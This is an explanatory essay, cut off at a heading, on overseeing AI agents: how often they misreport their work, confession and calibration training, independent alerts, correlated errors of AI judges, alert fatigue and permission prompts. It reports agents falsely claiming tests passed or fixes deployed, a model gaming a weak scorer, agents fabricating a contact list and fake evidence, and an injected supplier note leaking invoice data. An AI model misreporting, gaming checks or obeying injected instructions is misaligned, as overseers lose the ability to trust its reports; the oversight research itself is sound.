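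Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents admitted the gap in only 19.6%. Unlike the agent with the faulty filter, these agents could have found the gap by comparing their tool calls with the list of files.

The files contained planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew there was more to check.

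These percentages are probably higher than a typical company would see. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require a lot of reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

Agents report only some of their failures. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents named specific failing checks or missing features in 26% of failed steps, but in 52% they reported the step as complete and named no problem.

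Customer service is the setting closest to the invented company. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 1,730 failed conversations between agents and simulated customers. The agent claimed success in 36% of these failures and admitted the problem or handed it over in 44%. The other 20% were unclear, so agents flagged roughly 44% to 64% of their failures, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. Models varied widely, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%.

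In the telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. Independent checking may have kept the agents' reports accurate, but Advani cautions that telecom was a single setting and differed from the rest in other ways.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Benchmarks can exaggerate a problem by design, so evidence from ordinary work is useful. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls in total, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of session logs. For each session, the study compared the agent's stated plan, its final report and the log of what it did.

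On average, the final report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Some omission is reasonable, because a report that mentioned every action would just be another log. But an overseer who reads only the report learns nothing about most of the work.

The researchers also gave a language model each report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken. Its reconstructions scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. An incomplete report was also a weak warning sign. Reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

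The second part of the study asked whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. The researchers sorted planned, executed and reported steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They measured how far the agent had departed from its plan as

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both, in the same order. They then measured whether the report was closer to the plan or to the log:

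drift = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report

For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead read the file, edit it and read it again. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 0.33. If the agent reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both reported steps match the plan but only one matches the log, so drift is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

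Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. The median report did not lean towards the plan, but reports tended to lean towards it more as agents departed further from it (a rank correlation of 0.55). Where agents had departed furthest, their reports usually resembled the abandoned plan more than the work they had done.

Part of that correlation comes from how drift is measured. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, and drift cannot be positive. But high divergence does not mathematically require positive drift, so the tendency is probably real, though weaker than the correlation suggests. The measure also covers only the types and order of actions, so a report can follow the plan in this sense and still be right about the result.

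Some reports were wrong about the result. One agent wrote "All tests pass", but its log showed that it had only read files and searched the text of the tests, without running them. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no push. The researchers found these cases by checking a sample of claims against the logs, and they don't show how common false claims are.

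Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims the log did not support, using a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge each one. To test the model's judgments, they checked 99 of the claims by hand. The model rated 67% of them as supported, while the human reader accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.185. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. Because the model was too lenient, the true share may well be higher.

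Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a more reliable figure in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They found that 162 of 435 reports (37%) from randomly selected SWE-chat sessions contained at least one claim that the records behind the report contradicted or did not support. One researcher compared the reports with the records, and another verified the results.

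Some of these errors are trivial. In a separate set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded, one agent had reported 14 items on a to-do list that had ten. Other errors could do real damage. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version. Another merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." The tests and the push had really happened, so anyone who checked only those would have been reassured.

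In that set, 69% of the false or unsupported claims overstated what the agent had achieved. Resolving a problem took 4.3 more user messages on average, and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work, usually by claiming success too early. Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became less frequent overall, but the share that involved misreporting grew.

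Only 1,504 episodes showed how the problem was resolved. The agent corrected itself in 3% of those and needed the developer to object in 91%. These figures make agents look worse at correcting themselves than they are, because the count excludes errors that an agent fixes before the developer mentions them. It also excludes errors that the developer failed to notice, which matter most for oversight. About 5,800 of the sessions also came from SWE-chat, so the three studies overlap and do not independently confirm one another.

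### Training models to admit faults

If agents often have evidence of a failure and don't mention it, training might teach them to report it. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. But an answer that looks finished may score better than one that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the false claims in their study, although they did not test it.

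OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to separate the two. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user's request as usual.
2. A system message asks it for a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, both stated and implied, and assesses whether it followed each one. It also lists anything it was uncertain about.
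4. A separate scoring model rates the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the score for the main answer, so admitting to a fault costs the model nothing.

The scoring model checks whether the confession is complete and whether its evidence is sound, so no one has to determine in advance whether the answer broke the rules.

A model could presumably learn to trick this scoring model too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that it usually won't, because telling the truth is easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer with a fake solution, so it does better by faking. Lying in its confession may also work half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the scorer can easily verify that. If an honest confession succeeds more than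 half the time, the model does better by telling the truth.

In an experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained a model on writing tasks with strict word counts for each sentence, using a scoring model that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the scorer by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same weak scorer rated the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

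OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is the share of all runs, including those without a violation, in which the model broke an instruction and did not confess. To work out how reliably the model confesses its violations, we also need to know how often it broke instructions. If it did so in 40% of runs, it would have hidden 11% of its violations, but if it did so in only 10% of runs, it would have hidden 44%.

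Almost all the remaining misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore seems to help with the second premise but not the first. It might get an agent to admit that the database rejected 40 deletions, but it would not help with the faulty filter. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about.

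Confessions were still a small-scale proof of concept when OpenAI described them, and better reporting in one kind of test may not carry over to others. OpenAI had earlier trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work and found that they hid or denied the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped somewhat, since the study had no models without it for comparison.

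Another approach is to train a model to give accurate probabilities. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes earlier work by Damani and colleagues that did this with the Brier score, which penalises a model by the square of the difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A model that says 90% and fails gets a penalty of 0.81, while one that says 50% and fails gets 0.25. If the true chance of success is q and the model states s, its expected penalty is

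q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s²

which is lowest when s = q. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability. This earlier work trained models to judge single answers, however, and not whether a long task would eventually succeed. A low penalty is also no guarantee of useful flags. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time and says "35%" about every task is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

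### What the overseer does with a flag

The third premise has less evidence behind it because these studies measured what agents reported, not how people responded. Chen and colleagues came closest by having a language model rate 3,149 of the agents' requests for help. It rated 74.1% as giving a person enough information to act immediately. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% were unclear about what the agent had already changed or checked. An employee might learn that the database was refusing deletions without learning which accounts had already been deleted.

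Older research on automation suggests that flags can also make people less likely to notice problems that aren't flagged. In Skitka's flight simulations, students who had a computer aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students who worked without it. That aid probably announced events far more reliably than most agents flag their own failures. Employees who get used to agents asking for help may similarly stop checking the actions where the agents don't ask. A company could measure how often this happens with AI agents by planting errors.

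### What silence is worth

Even if the employee acts on every flag, some harmful actions will arrive without one. How much should the employee worry about an unflagged action? The answer depends on three numbers:

- p is the base rate of harmful actions.
- r, the flag recall, is the share of harmful actions that the agent flags.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless actions that it flags anyway.

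A harmful action goes unflagged with probability 1 − r, so unflagged harmful actions make up p(1 − r) of the total. Unflagged harmless actions make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The risk that an unflagged action is harmful is the first group divided by both groups together:

risk after silence = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that the invented company's agents flag 60% of harmful actions, which is towards the upper end of the range in Advani's customer-service conversations, and 5% of harmless ones:

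| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (10 a day) | 6 | 4 |
| Harmless (990 a day) | 49.5 | 940.5 |
| Share that is harmful | 10.8% | 0.42% |

About one flagged action in nine is harmful, compared with one in a hundred overall, so the employee should certainly read the flags. But 4 of the 10 harmful actions go unflagged, and the absence of a flag only lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.42%. For it to lower the risk tenfold, the agents would have to flag about 91% of harmful actions. If an agent flags harmful and harmless actions equally often (r = f), the absence of a flag leaves the risk at exactly p. An agent that can barely tell its successes from its failures, like those that Kaddour and colleagues tested, would be close to that point.

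Whether a risk of 0.42% is low enough to skip a check depends on the stakes. When the agent flags nothing, the loss at which the same 30-second check as before is worthwhile rises from $62.50 to about $148. That is a good reason to skip checks on more of the small refunds, but not on a deletion that could cost $100,000. Even if only one such deletion in a thousand is harmful, checking an unflagged one is worth about $34.

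One alternative to interpreting an agent's silence is to require it to report its status as it works. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a system that halted an agent whenever a required status marker was missing. The system stopped 22.7% of runs, typically when the agent was asking for clarification, so the main drawback was unfinished work. The paper concludes that an agent's status reports are useful for diagnosis but unsafe as the sole authority when the surrounding software can establish the same facts. Requiring reports also doesn't help when an agent hasn't recognised its error, because it will report that all is well.

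Some harmful actions are almost certainly more likely to be flagged than others, but the formula also treats them all as equally likely. Suppose that 5 of the company's 10 daily errors produce a visible sign, such as a refused deletion, and the agents flag all of them. The other 5 are silent failures, and the agents flag only one. Recall is still 60% and the risk after silence is still 0.42%, but all four unflagged errors are now silent failures. The employee would also find those hardest to catch, so a check would probably reveal fewer than 80% of them.

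## Alerts that do not depend on the agent noticing its failure

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

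| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman. The software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object. The software treated it as stationary. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane. |
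| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. It could no longer steer around her, and began a one-second pause during which it would not brake. |
| 0.2 | The pause ended. The software began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert. |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel. The car was travelling at 39 mph. |

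The sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop, but the software never recognized that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they routinely encountered them.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The pause gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the pause began. An alert at that point would probably have come too late to prevent the collision, since the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. More fundamentally, no alert could sound until the software had correctly interpreted what was in front of the car.

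The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's software switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test with a dummy also found the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed substantially.

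The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safeguards against complacency as a contributing cause. Uber had put two employees in each car until about five months before the crash, when it gave both jobs to one person. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's.

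Uber therefore relied on an operator to catch the software's mistakes, and on the same software to warn the operator. An independent alert avoids this dependence by using evidence that the agent neither writes nor interprets. Volvo's system would have provided such an alert, because it had its own radar and camera and didn't need Uber's software to recognise a pedestrian.

### What can trigger an alert

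The simplest failure to detect is an agent that has stopped working. A watchdog timer is a countdown, preferably on a separate machine, that restarts whenever the agent completes a tool call. If five minutes pass without one, the timer alerts a person or ends the run. A heartbeat is a short message that the agent's computer sends at regular intervals, and a monitor raises an alert when the messages stop. But if a background program sends the heartbeat regardless of what the agent is doing, the messages will continue even when the agent is stuck.

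Neither method detects an agent that keeps working but does the wrong thing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate passed or failed each test conversation, but it checked only for crashes, missing responses and a few fixed conditions. In one set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed another 144 in which the agent responded but an AI judge noted a problem with the quality of its work.

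**Limits** catch some of the agents that keep going. The surrounding software tracks an agent's running time, spending or number of actions, and pauses the agent when it reaches a set maximum. At the invented company, the software might pause an agent after it issues $2,000 of refunds in an hour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends time limits because one agent may start others that keep running after it has shut down. The report also recommends limits on the total number of agents and the resources they use, since ten agents can each stay within their own limit and still do a lot of damage together.

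Whether a limit catches a failure depends on what it counts. A limit on deleted records might catch the faulty filter that deletes 300 live accounts, but a limit on commands would miss it because the deletion takes only one command. No limit of this kind would catch a single $20 refund to the wrong person.

**Data rules** are conditions that must always hold. For example, a refund can't exceed the original payment, and every order must belong to an existing customer. If a proposed change would break a rule, the database refuses it or raises an alert. A rule against deleting any account with an order in the past 30 days would probably have stopped most of the 300 deletions. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand, and a harmful action can still satisfy all of them, as when a refund of the right amount goes to the wrong customer.

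**State comparison** checks what the agent says it has done against the system that holds the result. If the agent reports that it removed 340 duplicate accounts, a separate program looks up those accounts and counts how many remain. If the database had rejected 40 of the deletions, the program would find those 40 accounts still there. This check would miss a misunderstanding about what counts as a duplicate, because the agent's report would still match the database.

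The comparison is also worthless if the agent created the evidence. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. An automated check that the file existed would have passed. Counting the contacts in the file, or checking who had created it and what it was based on, would have exposed the problem.

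State comparison can raise false alarms too. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of how benchmarks score agents, found that comparing databases sometimes penalised an agent for reaching a legitimate result by a route the test's designers had not considered. It also found that some runs passed even though the agent had broken the required procedure. A company that cares how a refund was authorised has to check the action log as well as the final balance.

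**Complaints** give the company outside evidence of failures that the agent may have missed, such as a refund that never arrived. The company needs a complaints channel that its agents do not control, a way to link each complaint to the action behind it, and an alert when complaints rise above their usual level. If the same agent answers complaints and marks them as resolved, the alert is no longer independent. Complaints also come after the harm, and some failures produce none. A customer may not find out that the agent sent their address to a stranger, and one who receives too much money has little reason to report it.

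**Random audits** can find failures that nobody anticipated. Each day, a program picks actions at random, including those where the agent reported no problem, and a person checks them against the original records. If a share p of actions is harmful and a check reveals the harm with probability h, the chance of finding at least one harmful action in n audits is approximately

1 − (1 − ph)ⁿ

At the invented company, where p is 1% and h is 80%, auditing 50 of the day's 1,000 actions gives a 33% chance of finding a harmful one. After five days the chance is 87%. Audits are therefore a good way to measure how often errors happen but a poor way to stop individual errors. Even so, if 250 audits find nothing, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate of detectable errors is below about 1.2%. Those audits will probably miss an error that happens once in 10,000 actions, so the company should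 audit irreversible or expensive actions much more often than routine ones.

This works only if the selection is random. Uber's checks of its in-car recordings were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. They caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but Uber could not tell from them how common violations were among operators nobody had reported.

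**A separate model** can read far more than a human auditor. The surrounding software gives it the action log, the relevant records and the company's policy, and it flags actions that appear to break the policy. Some coding tools already use a model in a similar way to decide which commands need a person's approval. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on whether agents' work met specific requirements. On coding tasks, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, nearly as high as the human annotators' 90.5%. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of met requirements and the share of unmet ones that the judge gets right, so passing everything scores only 50%.)

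Detecting a failure helps only if someone is told about it. The AI judge reviewed 220 of the coffee agent's conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125. Most of these notes concerned the order itself or the step where the customer confirms it. But the judge could score only the customer's intent, personalisation and "brand voice", so it filed nearly all of these problems under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores and passed all 220 conversations. The gate also raised no alert on a batch of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a company should use automated judging to catch known problems, not to replace human review.

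### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose the invented company's agents fail to flag 4 of their 10 harmful actions a day, and the company adds a second model that catches 70% of harmful actions overall. If the second model's misses are unrelated to the agents' misses, it will catch 70% of the remaining four, leaving 1.2 a day. But if the same actions are hard for both to recognize, it might catch only 30% of the four, leaving 2.8, and still reach 70% overall by catching nearly all of the six that the agents had already flagged. A test on all ten would give 70% in both cases, so the company should test the second model on the harmful actions that its agents miss.

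Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the general case. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of harmful actions that each check misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here the two checks' miss rates, m₁ and m₂, are 0.4 and 0.3. If their misses are uncorrelated, both checks miss 12% of harmful actions, or 1.2 a day. For both to miss 2.8 a day, the correlation would have to be about 0.71.

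There is good evidence that models' errors are correlated, though usually less strongly than that:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them.
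- On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
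- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with a different kind of AI judge, called a decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this to a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation:

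effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges like these cannot raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The sentences were often ambiguous even to people, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained little of the gap. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled shopping data, also estimated that its 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although that panel did outperform every individual judge.

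A second model is still worth having with correlations of this size. In the test by Gorbett and colleagues, errors in models' written verdicts on factual claims had an average correlation of 0.25. In the company's case, that would leave 1.8 harmful actions a day that both checks miss, and Kohli's 0.391 would leave 2.1, so the second model would catch about half of the errors that the agents missed. But the correlation may be higher when one model checks another's work than when both answer fixed questions, so a company can't assume that these figures apply to its own agents.

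Companies often try to make checks more independent by choosing a model from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they used one method to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. The formula helps explain why. If the second model missed 20% of harmful actions instead of 30%, the 1.8 joint misses would fall to 1.3, while cutting the correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 would reduce them only to 1.5. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore help more than choosing a less similar one.

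In the most direct test, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models looked for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than Claude. Song could not verify the original records of the Claude reviews, which makes the comparison less certain.

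Some evidence suggests that different models make different errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five judging methods with each of two models and examined the cases that at least four methods got wrong. Most of these errors with GPT-5-mini were successful runs that it rejected, while 71 of the 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B were failed runs that it accepted. Only 22 cases were common to both models.

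For oversight, though, the dangerous errors are the failed runs that a judge accepts. GPT-5-mini accepted 18 failed runs, and Qwen accepted 17 of the same ones. The benefit of adding a second judge therefore depends on which one the company already uses. GPT-5-mini would have caught most of Qwen's 71 misses, but Qwen would have caught only one of GPT-5-mini's 18.

A company can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give models two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "the refund went to the customer who placed the order" and "the refund went to someone else". A model that accepts both is wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. The number of shared errors found this way is a minimum, because the method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Their answers are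 then consistent, and the company can find the mistake only by checking its records.

Two checks can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the models. If the second model reads only the agent's summary, a false summary will mislead it even if it was trained differently. If the same ambiguous policy guides both models, they may misread it in the same way. It helps to ask whether one fault could both cause the harm and stop the alert. In Tempe it could, because the software that failed to recognise the woman's path also controlled the warning. An agent's misunderstanding is much less likely to affect a database rule, unless the person who wrote the rule had the same misunderstanding.

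### How many alerts are real

An alert can be independent and still be wrong most of the time. Let p again be the base rate, and let r and f now be the shares of harmful and harmless actions that trigger an alert. Real alerts make up pr of all actions, and false alarms make up (1 − p)f, so

share of alerts that are real = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

This share is called precision. For an alert that catches 70% of the invented company's harmful actions, it depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

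| False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 7 | 49.5 | 12% |
| 1% | 7 | 9.9 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 1 | 88% |

When an alert wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, seven out of eight of its warnings are false. Even if it caught every harmful action at the same false-alarm rate, only 17% of its warnings would be correct.

Precision is lower still when the alert covers only what the agent has not flagged, because fewer harmful actions remain to be found. In the earlier example, the agents left about 945 actions unflagged, 4 of them harmful. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a second alert would catch 2.8 of the 4 and raise about 9 false alarms, for a precision of 23%. If it shared the agents' blind spots and caught only 1.2, more harm would go undetected and precision would fall to 11%, making each alert less believable.

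### When people stop responding

Hospital doctors have long dismissed many of the warnings that electronic records give them about possible drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by Poly and colleagues (2020), found average override rates from 46% to 96%. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. An override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors have stopped paying attention or the alerts were useless.

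*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined why clinicians dismiss alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

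The number of patients clinicians saw had no detectable effect on their responses, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that clinicians respond less when alerts arrive together or repeat what they already know, rather than simply getting tired of alerts. The study was observational, so something else about complicated visits could explain part of the pattern. But a company could reasonably start by removing repeats. If the database rejects 40 deletions for the same reason, the employee needs one alert that lists all 40 accounts.

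The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, set limits on how many alarms one operator should have to handle. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion. Under the current American standard, ISA-18.2, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is very likely acceptable, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is a flood. The British guide EEMUA 191 gives a similar figure for normal operation.

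One alarm every ten minutes comes to 48 over an eight-hour day, and two come to 96. In the precision table, the alert with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 57 alarms a day, and the one with a 10% rate would produce 106, which is above the maximum of 96. If the company grew to 5,000 actions a day, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 85. These limits are a rough guide, because a refinery operator has to act on an alarm to keep the plant safe, while checking a refund may take 30 seconds and can often wait. Even so, a false-alarm rate that one employee can handle today may be far too high once there are more agents.

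### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A false alarm wastes a few seconds, while a missed harm can be a disaster. That is a reason for the company to accept low precision whenever the stakes are high. At the earlier figures of $100,000 for a deletion and $0.50 for a check, checking alerts is worthwhile as long as at least one in 160,000 is real.

But checking 160,000 alerts at 30 seconds each would take more than 1,300 hours. The calculation also assumes that the employee examines the last alert as carefully as the first. Suppose the company can choose between two alert systems. One catches 9 of the 10 daily harms and raises 198 false alarms, and the other catches 7 and raises 20. The first is better only if the employee still responds properly to at least 78% of the real alerts among its 207. If Ancker's clinicians are any guide, the company should measure the employee's response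 rate before relying on it.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alert does. Braking hard for no reason can cause an accident, while an unnecessary warning sound is merely annoying, though it becomes less effective if it happens often. Uber's pause withheld both the braking and the warning. A company can set a different threshold for each response. For example, it could hold every large deletion for 24 hours, so that a false alarm only delays the work, and interrupt an employee only when the evidence is stronger. This does not help with actions that cannot wait or be reversed, such as sending a message that discloses someone's address. For those, the company may have to accept more false alarms and hire enough people to check them.

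An organization that fears false alarms should also test whether they would occur. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking system could stay on, and gradually removed the one-second pause. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

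## Approving an agent's actions one by one

An alert interrupts a person when something looks wrong. A permission prompt interrupts whether or not anything looks wrong, on the theory that someone who has to click before every action will also think before every action. It works like this:

1. The agent writes a tool call, such as a command that deletes a set of customer accounts.
2. The surrounding software holds the call and compares it with a list of rules. A rule may allow the call, refuse it or require a person's answer.
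3. If a person has to answer, the software shows them the call, often with a short description that the agent wrote.
4. The person allows this call, allows all calls of the same kind from then on, or refuses.
5. The software runs the call or tells the agent about the refusal, and the agent continues.

The value of an approval prompt depends on how carefully the person checks the action in the few seconds before clicking. The prompt looks like the strictest safeguard available because nothing can go wrong while the agent waits, but that protection ends once the person approves the action.

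### Why people stop reading

At the invented company, prompting for every action would mean 1,000 prompts a day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such prompts and surveyed 115. One interviewee called reading each request exhausting, and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. This decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar prompts is usually called approval fatigue.

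The prompts are also much alike, and the right answer is nearly always yes. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, about half of active users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. For instance, a rule that allows every Python program also allows one that deletes the customer database. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off.

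Even a careful reader can approve the wrong action, because the prompt may not contain the evidence needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but the action is wrong because of how the agent built the file several steps earlier.

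The researchers tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
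| The same information, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it around the action's consequence may also have helped, but the study was too small to rule out that the arrangement had no effect. Context also takes time to read. At 39 seconds each, 1,000 prompts would take nearly 11 hours, so giving employees enough context to answer well also makes a large number of prompts harder to get through.

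### One dangerous command among many

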